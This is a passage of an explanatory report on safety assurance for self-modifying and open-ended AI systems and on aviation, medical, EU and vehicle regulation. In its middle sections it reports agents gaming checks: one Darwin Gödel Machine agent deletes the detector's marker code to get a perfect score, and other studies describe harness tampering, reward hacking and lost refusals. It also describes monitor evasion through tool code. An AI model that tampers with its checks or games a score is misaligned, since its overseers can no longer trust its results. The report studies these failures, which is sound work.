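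It is harder to show that a new version of an open-ended system is no worse than the last, because the system's value lies in producing things that people could not have predicted from its earlier products. The new version may pursue tasks that the old one never attempted, and for those tasks "no worse" has no clear meaning. The definition of open-endedness allows developers to limit each change to a small step, but they would still have to show that a small change in the code makes only a small change in behaviour. Experiments have already measured losses of safety in agents that modify themselves, so developers cannot safely assume that a new version of such an agent is no worse. To address this problem, some safety standards and laws restrict learning during use.

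Engineers can sometimes base the safety claim on a part that doesn't change. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions into separate, simple subsystems. The test record of a fixed monitor can then remain valid while the system it monitors changes, as long as the monitor keeps receiving the same kinds of input. But an inventive system may send it new kinds of input, which the record would not cover.

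### Watching for drift

Monitoring can show that the assumptions behind a test record no longer hold because the system or its environment has changed, which engineers call drift. Salako and Muhammad (2026) suggest tying each record to a software version and a narrow set of conditions, such as dry daytime city driving at a given speed, and repeating the assessment as evidence accumulates after an update or a change in conditions.

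Counting accidents is a slow way to detect drift in a very safe system. If an update raises the failure rate from one in a billion hours to one in a million, a fleet running 24,000 hours a day will take about six weeks on average to have its first failure. By then, a company that updates daily will have released about 40 more versions, and if they all inherited the fault, that failure may be the first sign of it.

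Bishop and colleagues therefore distinguish lagging indicators, such as accidents, from leading ones, such as near misses or human drivers having to take over. Leading indicators occur often enough to reveal a change within days. But relying on them requires an argument that near misses and accidents rise and fall together. That may not hold for a system that has learned a new way of driving, because it may also crash in new ways, without the usual near misses beforehand.

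When an alarm goes off, the operator can return to an older version with a longer record. But the alarm doesn't add hours to the record of the version that caused it, and if the monitors raise no alarm, that is evidence only about the kinds of trouble they can detect.

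## What happens to safety when agents modify themselves?

Researchers can let a self-modifying agent change itself for a while, then give the old and new versions the same safety tests to see whether the new one is "no worse". Most of these agents rewrite the harness (the code, instructions, memory and tools through which the language model works) and leave the model itself unchanged.

Papers on self-modifying agents report three different problems, often under one name. An agent may start carrying out harmful requests it used to refuse, which matters mainly if someone makes such requests. It may learn something useful in one setting and apply it in another where it causes harm, which can happen even when users mean well. Or it may find ways to raise its score without doing better work, which makes the evidence an assessor would rely on unreliable.

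### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed parameters and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats a loop:

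1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scorers and agents with few offspring have better odds, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on coding problems. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

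After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had, for example, given themselves finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, which makes them stepping stones in Stanley and Lehman's sense. A version without the archive, which always modified its latest agent, did worse.

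Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the agents in a sandbox with time limits and limited network access, and let them modify only their own Python code. People monitored the changes, and the archive recorded each agent's ancestry. The agents couldn't alter the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. The researchers found no sign of malicious behaviour.

Several systems have extended the design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges agents by all their descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a problem. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let agents edit the procedure that decides what to change next, which the original system kept fixed. The researchers evolved agents on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then had those agents produce new ones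 for a different task, grading Olympiad mathematics. After 50 rounds, the best agents they produced typically scored 0.63 out of 1, while those produced by the starting agent typically scored 0. Some of that gain came from learning the required answer format, which the starting agent got wrong.

At most, the evidence suggests that these systems have finite open-endedness. Zhang, Hu and colleagues cite the definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues, but they didn't measure how well an observer who had studied the earlier agents could predict later ones, although the archive would make such a test possible. The novelty probably runs out, as it did for AdA, because the tasks, the language model and the scoring all stay fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their own results, obtained under similar limits, don't establish unbounded improvement.

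Most of the safety experiments below involve even less change, sometimes only a few learning tasks. Agents can therefore become less safe without being open-ended, and nobody has measured how their safety would change over a long open-ended run.

### Gaming the measure

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also used their system to reduce a fault in the language model. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and a made-up result without running anything. To detect this, the researchers had the software add markers to the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating the log.

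After 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the fault. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it had disobeyed its instructions and removed the code that added the markers the detector looked for. Anyone choosing by score alone would have picked the agent that cheated. This happened even though the researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they saw more gaming when the code was visible.

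In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to look for similar edits in the published records of five systems. One such edit would overwrite an agent's measured accuracy with 100% before saving it.

| System | Iterations with at least one suspect edit |
|---|---|
| ADAS (a fixed agent designs other agents) | 84.6% |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% |
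| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% |
| AFlow (a search over workflows) | 18.3% |

Wang, Zhang and Shao count broken rules about matters such as permissions and record-keeping, whatever the agent intended and whether or not its score rose, so these figures don't mean that agents cheated in most iterations. The auditor also made mistakes in tests with planted edits, where it located 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would raise a false alarm in nearly half of iterations with ten harmless edits. False alarms are probably rarer in practice, because the researchers wrote the harmless test edits to resemble the bad ones.

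Gaming can also decline when agents modify themselves. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a system called AIDE² at the company Weco AI for eight days. The agents saw one set of scores as they worked, but the system kept a rewrite only if it did better on data hidden from them. It accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. On a family of tasks not used for selection, the rate of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a score, fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. This evidence comes from a single run, and 32% would still be far too high for a safety assessor to trust the agent's own test results.

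*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve with the agents instead of protecting one fixed test. It promotes a new evaluator only after checking its judgments against known correct answers, which are easier to get for coding than for most safety questions.

### Lost refusals

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested agents that updated their model, memory, tools or workflow. In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving SWE-bench problems and summarising the strategies it had used. The researchers then gave the agent these summaries and asked it to write harmful code. It refused 54.4% of the requests, down from 99.4% before the exercise, although the model's parameters hadn't changed.

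The workflow experiment used AFlow to optimise how an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B solved programming exercises. The final workflow made three independent attempts and chose among them. For harmful requests, the selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, such as code that contacted an attacker's server rather than code that only printed a message. Even before optimisation, the agent refused only 36.3% of harmful requests.

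Shao and colleagues tried to restore safety by adding instructions for the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, and for the workflow's selection step to pay attention to safety.

| Agent and measure | Before | After self-modification | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
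| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The instructions recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

Agents that retrained their own models also became less safe. Shao and colleagues tracked two models that trained by solving coding problems they set themselves. Safety scores gradually fell over 200 training steps, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Additional safety training raised one self-trained model's score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a similar decline across three model families and two training methods. Refusal rates started at 96–99%, fell 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps, and settled at around 70–75% by step 500.

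These tests use harmful requests from benchmarks, and automated judges usually score the answers. They show that an agent has become easier to misuse, not that it would do harm unprompted.

### Useful lessons in the wrong place

Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer service agent over 100 rounds, testing it with ten queries every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. Ten queries are too few to estimate a rate of unsafe behavior, but the episode shows that a single experience can make an agent unsafe after many safe rounds.

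In a larger set of 40 cases, the researchers wrote the memories, so the results show how agents respond to misleading experience, not how often they acquire it. Without memories, the models never chose the unsafe action. With the memories, they chose it in 71.8% of cases on average. Telling the models to treat memories as references reduced the average to 51.4%.

Agents can also carry a lesson into the wrong setting through the tools they make. Eight models each received 25 pairs of similar tasks, a harmless one followed by a security-sensitive one. On average they behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, either because the tool they had made was insecure or because they used a sound tool carelessly. Shao and colleagues recommend scanning new tools before storing them and checking them again before reuse, but they didn't test this.

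*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that save procedures from past tasks as reusable skills, and its tests included malicious users. Only these skills carried over between sessions. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method wrote unsafe skills, and 15 repeated the harm in a new session whose tasks were harmless.

A paired comparison is the most useful design for an assessor. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared each self-modifying agent with a twin that couldn't change itself. The agents acted as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to the user's email, calendar, health and financial records. Each of 48 sequences began with tasks that encouraged the agent to be quicker or more thorough. *SEABench* then switched off self-modification and tested whether the agent applied its new habits where they were unsafe. For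 example, one agent had written a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, instead of by default.

Self-modifying agents failed safety tests more often than their unchanging twins, but the main reported result, 316 failures in 720 tests against none, exaggerates the difference. The researchers first chose tests that the unchanging agent passed, then revised the wording up to five times to find versions that only the self-modifying agent failed. Across all the versions they tried, the self-modifying agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the twins 833 (24%). Even this eight-point gap may overstate the risk in ordinary use, because it comes from a search for failures. The researchers also used one of the three models under test, Kimi K2.5, to judge the results.

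The self-modifying agents became more useful, completing 47.2% of the 720 test tasks, compared with 35.7% for matching agents that did not modify themselves. They were least safe when they could change their tools and skills, with a failure rate of 55.8%, compared with 38.8% when they could change their standing instructions and 37.1% when they could change their memory.

Das and colleagues then built a monitor that read Kimi's reasoning and blocked answers that looked unsafe. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly blocked 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 54.8% of the harmful answers from agents that had changed their tools, because the reasoning could look harmless when the fault was in the tool's code. The monitor also needs reasoning that people can read, and the maker of Grok 4.3, another model in the study, encrypts that model's reasoning.

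### Why known failures keep running

A system may keep using a faulty version even after the failure is found. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using programs that check whether a user has permission before acting. Language models repeatedly edited the programs so that they would use fewer resources. The edited programs often stored the result of a permission check and reused it until the user's access token changed.

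The researchers then added a rule that let someone else withdraw the permission without changing the token. Programs that relied on the remembered result had passed every earlier test, but they kept acting after permission was withdrawn. In one experiment, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited became unsafe. The original program, which checked permission every time, remained correct.

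Another experiment used the archive and selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine, together with OpenEvolve, an open-source relative. After a rule changed, the system kept choosing an unsafe program in 22 of 48 runs because it relied on old scores, even though each of those archives already contained a correct program. When the researchers rescored the archives under the new rule and continued the search, all 48 runs ended with programs that were correct on the main tests, but three were still unsafe on tests that combined events in new ways.

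Safety depends partly on which programs a developer retests. In 72 runs, retesting only the programs chosen for further editing left 22 unsafe programs in use at the end. Retesting the program about to run left no unsafe programs, as measured by the main tests.

A faulty program can also survive when every proposed replacement fails, because many systems would keep the current version if no proposal beat it. In 14 cases where the current program and both proposed replacements were unsafe, this rule always kept the unsafe program running, while returning to the original program always restored safety. The original was also a better starting point for repairs. Across the same 42 faulty programs, six rounds of editing left 14 unsafe when they started from the current version and one when they started from the original.

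Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried these safeguards over 12 rounds of editing, starting from correct programs. One was to test every candidate fully, and another was to return to an earlier program that passed the current tests, or pause if none did. Both ended with fully correct programs and cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of testing.

This is the most encouraging result for self-modifying systems, but it comes from small authorisation tasks with a correct original program and reliable tests. The original could replace any later version because they all did the same job. An agent that has taken on new kinds of work may have no earlier version that can do it. In a flight controller, pausing until a safe program is available could itself be catastrophic.

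## What do safety standards and laws require of software that learns?

Most rules for software that learns are based on retesting each version before it runs, the same safeguard that kept those small authorisation programs correct. Regulators generally let a system learn before approval and treat anything it learns afterwards as a change to the approved product. Aviation applies this approach most strictly. It needs new rules for machine learning because its existing software standard assumes that people wrote down how the software should behave.

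### Tracing code to requirements

RTCA published the software standard DO-178C in 2011, and the FAA and EASA accept it as a way to show that software is fit to fly. It sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could do, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. A developer has to meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

Engineers first write down what the software must do, then refine those requirements until a programmer can turn each one directly into code. They keep a record that links every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code to a requirement. They use these links to find requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for. Such code might do something unexpected in flight.

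Engineers also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Suppose the software must sound a horn if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. The code is one decision with two conditions. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three cases: low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down. If the tests for all the requirements never run some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

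If a neural network decides when to sound the horn, engineers can easily trace and test the program that runs the network, which is a short series of multiplications and additions. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. Measuring coverage doesn't help either. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

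Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at three aerospace companies, add that a trained network responds consistently to similar inputs. But nobody has written a design to compare the network with, so even a frozen network, which learns nothing in use, fits DO-178C badly.

### Learning assurance

EASA wants developers to replace the missing links with learning assurance, which is evidence that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The developer first defines the operational domain and the quality of data it requires, then prepares separate data sets for training, tuning and testing the network. After training, the developer must quantify how well the network will perform on data it has never seen, and show that it tolerates small disturbances in its inputs. Finally, the developer converts the network into the version that will run on the aircraft and shows that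 the conversion has not made it worse.

Testing can supply only part of this evidence, because no finite test set can certify a network over a large input space, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). Researchers have therefore turned to mathematical proof. An early tool, Reluplex, proved ten properties of small networks made for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the collision avoidance system.

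EASA limits what learned software may do because the methods are immature. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA initially accepts components trained on labelled examples only at level C or below, and components trained on unlabelled data only at level D. A developer can't claim a lower level by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system.

In November 2025 EASA began turning this guidance into formal rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI. AIN reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) that the public had three months to comment. EASA explained in Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway* that it currently does not permit continual learning during certified operations. Developers train the system offline, introduce each new model through a controlled and documented change, and monitor the system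 in service for deviations.

Under these rules, an airline's supplier could collect a year of flight data, retrain a network on the ground and submit the retrained network as an update. A flight controller that invents manoeuvres with passengers on board could not be approved. Even a system that was produced by open-ended search and no longer learns could have difficulty getting approved, because the 2024 guidance concentrates on learning from labelled examples, while searches such as POET learn by trial and error.

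The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that regulators should not grant AI even limited authority in safety-critical settings. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft and air traffic control.

### The 2026 concept paper

Proposed Issue 03, the June 2026 concept paper in which EASA first covered level 3 systems, also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (programs that reason from explicit knowledge), according to EASA. Reinforcement learning is the technique closest to open-ended search, but adding it doesn't by itself permit learning in flight. Developers can train a network by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it, as the tokamak researchers did. EASA's announcement lists no change to the rule on learning in use.

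The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes the new paper's opening chapters. EASA treats the operational domain, meaning the conditions for which the developer has declared a system suitable, as a substitute for tracing. An engineer who can't link an output to a requirement can at least show that the system produced it under those conditions. The paper covers only AI built for specific jobs and states that artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified".

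EASA might also reduce a system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic kinds of failure. Developers could gather evidence through "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside real operations. For level 3 systems, EASA proposes that an independent system could do the monitoring that a human would otherwise do.

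Shadow operations, like other tests, would suit a frozen system better than a changing one, because the results may no longer apply once the system changes. In one set of slides, EASA lists the adaptivity of AI among the challenges and puts a question mark beside fully autonomous AI, which it describes as future work "if considered acceptable" for high-risk uses.

### What aviation has finalised

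Neither EASA's proposal nor the main industry standard was final by early October 2026. EASA's proposal sets out general requirements, and a second proposal is supposed to write them into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists the 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks the task covers, from aircraft design to ground handling. EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, but it had not appeared in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* by the end of May. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements. The concept papers are non-binding guidance, and comments on Proposed Issue 03 closed only in August.

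A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European body for aviation electronics standards, and SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, is writing the industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, later gave a target of 31 December 2026, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that the standard was still a draft on 2 October.

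The first issue will cover only networks that learn offline from labelled examples and don't adapt in use, up to level C. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027. Assurance levels for air traffic software run from 1, the strictest, to 4. Here the draft is slightly more permissive than EASA's 2024 guidance because it extends to level 2, which EASA initially excludes.

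The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Under its 2024 roadmap, the first approvals will go to "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, rather than "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one of the first projects, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that replaces a heavy calculation and suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, since the pilot can ignore the advice. The FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, a document that settles a certification question for a particular case.

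The FAA and the committee also disagree about whether evidence should concern the development process or the finished network. In June 2026, the FAA and EASA agreed to regular leadership reviews of certification and flight-deck automation (Ryan, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report published that month, still recommended developing new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

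### Approving changes in advance

US medical device rules allow more change after approval. Ordinarily, a manufacturer that significantly changes a device has to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review it again. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

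- a description of the specific modifications that the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for each, covering the data, the retraining, the tests the new version must pass and the way it will reach users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The FDA advises manufacturers to include only a limited number of modifications in the plan, each specific enough to test. The modifications must not change the device's intended use. The plan can cover both automatic and manual updates, so in principle it could permit a narrow form of continual learning.

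A 2019 FDA discussion paper gives an example of where the permission ends. Software in an intensive care unit monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. If retraining achieves that, the manufacturer can release the new version and document the change. But if the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this, the FDA would have to review the new claim because the plan didn't cover prediction.

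Only the early warning, the more valuable discovery, needs fresh review. That requirement is reasonable because doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm. They might give a drug to a patient who still looked well, and nobody would have tested whether this helped.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, a category that includes software for sorting emergency patients by urgency. A provider has to assess such a system against the Act's requirements before selling it, and assess it again after a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if it affects the system's compliance and the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment, or if it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

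Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Act therefore permits continual learning, as long as the provider can specify beforehand what the learning may change.

Article 15 also requires safeguards against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later training data. Suppose hospital software wrongly rates a group of patients as low risk, so doctors order fewer tests for them and the hospital records fewer illnesses in that group. Training the software on those records would reinforce the error, and a monitor that relied on the same records would not detect it.

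The Act leaves aircraft to EASA, which must take account of the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. These include the rule on feedback loops but not the exception for planned changes, which is in Section 5. EASA therefore has to address the dangers of continual learning, but the Act doesn't require EASA to allow it.

Most of these duties have not taken effect. The EU originally planned to apply the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026, with an extra year for AI built into regulated products. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval in June 2026 to an amendment that simplifies the Act. The amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Nobody has yet had to show under the Act that a continual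 learning programme stayed within what the provider had described.

### Road vehicles

The rules for road vehicles differ mainly in who accepts the evidence. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no authority approves the design before sale. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case but does not prescribe particular technologies or tests. The committee writing ED-324 has drawn on UL 4600.

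The EU, Japan and many other countries apply a United Nations regulation, No. 156, to vehicle software updates. An authority examines the manufacturer's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer then judges whether each update affects anything the vehicle's approval covers, and returns to the authority if it does. The regulation defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, including new configuration parameters. That definition fits a retrained driving network sent to a whole fleet, but it fits less well when a car adjusts its own network as it drives, because there is no package.

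### The envelope

Under each of these regimes, the developer sets limits for the system and a procedure for staying within them, and the authority accepts both before anyone uses it. Changes within the limits then need little or no new approval.

| Regime | What is fixed beforehand | What needs fresh acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's 2025 proposal | The trained model and its operational domain | Model updates, through controlled change |
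| US medical devices with a change plan | Specific modifications, tests and release procedure | A significant change outside the plan |
| EU AI Act | Changes described in the technical documentation | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose |
| UN rules on vehicle software | The manufacturer's process for managing updates | An update that affects the vehicle's approval |

Whether open-ended change could fit in an envelope depends on how the developer describes the limits. A list of changes won't work for long, because the longer an open-ended system runs, the harder its products are to predict at the time the authority accepts the plan. The intensive care alarm's list became inadequate after one surprise.

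The developer could instead describe properties that every change must keep, such as the inputs the system may use, the actions it may take and the tests it must pass. The system could change in unexpected ways in every other respect. A plan for the program that produces theorems could require only that each one have a machine-checked proof, and the program could keep producing new theorems indefinitely under that plan. A plan for the intensive care software might fix its input signals, its single output and a maximum rate of missed emergencies. The software could then discover increasingly strange patterns in a heartbeat while staying within the plan. But this works only if the listed properties are enough to ensure safety, and it doesn't allow the system to develop unexpected new purposes.

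Even with the right tests, an envelope is more likely to let through an unacceptable update from an inventive system than from an ordinary product, because the inventive system tries more updates. Suppose the test in a plan wrongly passes 5% of unacceptable updates. A manufacturer that tries one unacceptable update has a 5% chance of releasing it. If a system proposes 100 unacceptable updates, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. One Darwin Gödel Machine agent cheated, but a system that makes enough attempts can get an unacceptable update through without cheating. A plan for such a system would therefore have to limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter as they accumulate, and use fresh test data so that the system doesn't learn the answers.

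An authority could also approve a new envelope whenever the system outgrows the old one. Discovery could then continue in steps, as fast as the authority can review plans. This process would suit a medical device updated every few months much better than an agent that rewrites its tools every hour.

### Frontier AI models

The most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, have no equivalent of a type certificate. Their developers mostly work under safety frameworks that they wrote themselves and can change. These frameworks typically list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and set out the safeguards the company will add if tests find them.

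New state laws in the US put some legal force behind the frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws cover disclosure and process, but they don't require a developer to prove to an authority that a model is acceptably safe before releasing it.

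California requires a developer to publish a report on each new frontier model and on each "substantially modified" version. An agent that rewrites only its harness, the software around the model, could change a great deal without clearly triggering this requirement.

The EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Here too, developers largely set out in their own documents how they will do this.

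Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a report arguing that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the argument that October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

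An aviation authority could not issue a certificate on those terms, because the applicant has to show compliance and a reviewer's best guess is not enough. METR also had no power to withhold approval. But it had access to examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reason for agreeing, that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, applies only to models of about the same capability. For each more capable model, Anthropic would need to make that case again or show that its safeguards would hold even if the model could cause a catastrophe.

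## Should a certificate cover the training process or its product?

Making a new safety case for every model takes time and money. A developer might prefer approval for its process for making models, so that some of the trust carries over to each new one. The FAA and the committee writing ED-324 already disagree about whether evidence should concern the development process or the finished network, and open-ended search makes the choice harder.

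Product certification takes one output of the search, freezes it and evaluates it on its own. The search itself needs no approval, so developers can run it however they like. Process certification approves the method, so its later outputs need less scrutiny. Aviation already does this in manufacturing, where a company with an FAA production certificate can build more aircraft of an approved design without making the whole case again for each one. Open-ended discovery is different because its outputs are not copies of an approved design.

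### When a tool needs approval of its own

Engineers who write aircraft software face a smaller version of this choice whenever they use a tool, such as a program that turns diagrams into source code, that may introduce mistakes. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains DO-330, a companion to DO-178C that covers such tools. Engineers must qualify a tool, which means establishing that it is fit for a particular project, if it replaces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output.

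The amount of evidence required depends on what the tool could do wrong. A code generator has to meet 76 objectives if it writes level A software and nobody reviews the code against the diagrams. A tool that only looks for errors can miss one but can't put one into the aircraft, so it usually has to meet 14 objectives, and its makers don't have to show how they developed it. Compilers usually need no qualification because engineers test the compiled software.

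In September 2026 EASA restated this rule for AI tools in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Other industries may get similar rules. A draft international standard, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to slides from ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026).

An open-ended search that designs flight controllers would be a tool in this sense. Engineers would have to qualify the search unless they could fully verify each controller it produced. Qualifying it would be much harder than qualifying a code generator. The makers of a code generator can specify which code each diagram should become and then show that the tool meets the specification, but nobody can specify in advance which controllers an open-ended search should find. If a controller is too complicated to verify fully, its developer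 therefore can't satisfy either half of the rule.

### Proving the compiler or checking each translation

Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor, show what both routes look like when they work. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, sets them out formally. Let S be a source program, C the compiled code, and S ≈ C the claim that C behaves as S prescribes. A verified compiler comes with a proof that

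for every S and C, if the compiler turns S into C, then S ≈ C.

The alternative, translation validation, leaves the compiler alone and runs another program, the validator, on each result. A verified validator comes with a proof that

for every S and C, if the validator accepts the pair S and C, then S ≈ C.

The validator's guarantee doesn't depend on the compiler. The compiler can be badly written or different every day, and any code that passes is still correct. Leroy shows that an unverified compiler combined with a verified validator gives guarantees as strong as a verified compiler does. However, the validator will reject some good code, because no program can decide in every case whether two other programs behave alike.

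Researchers have checked compiler output for real software. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) cites work that validated the compiled code of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 9,500 lines of C, even though gcc, an ordinary compiler, had produced it. According to *Translation Certification for Smart Contracts* (2022), checking each run may take less work than proving the compiler correct and is less affected by changes to the compiler.

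In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (Rinard, 2026), a supervised AI coding agent wrote two versions of each of three compiler optimizations. One version came with a proof that the optimization is always correct. The other issued a certificate for each program it changed, and a proven checker examined the certificate. The proven versions took 7.6 to 19.9 times as much of the agent's working time as the certificate-issuing versions. The ratio falls to about four if the certificate side includes the work on the checker, which later optimizations can share.

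Changes to a proven optimization broke its proof, and the repairs spread to other proofs. The agent also chose slower algorithms because they were easier to prove correct, and repeatedly tried to narrow what the optimizations did. On the benchmark that took longest to compile, one proven optimization took nearly ten times as long as its rival, even including the rival's check. On a short program it took only about a third as long, because the check accounted for most of the rival's time. These results come from one agent and one small compiler, but broken proofs should be a bigger problem for an open-ended process, because it changes constantly.

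Framatome, a French nuclear company, uses both routes for software that shuts down reactors. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how engineers draw the control logic as a diagram, which a generator turns into C code. A separate verifier then checks that every block and connection in the code matches the diagram and that the blocks run in a permissible order. The verifier shares no code with the generator, so that one hidden fault can't affect both. After this check, CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, produces the final program. Framatome still has to validate the complete system, because these steps would faithfully translate any mistake in the diagram into the program.

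Both routes depend on S, the original that the result must match, but a controller found by open-ended search has no original. Engineers can state some properties it must have, but meeting those may not make it safe.

### A frozen agent for an inspection robot

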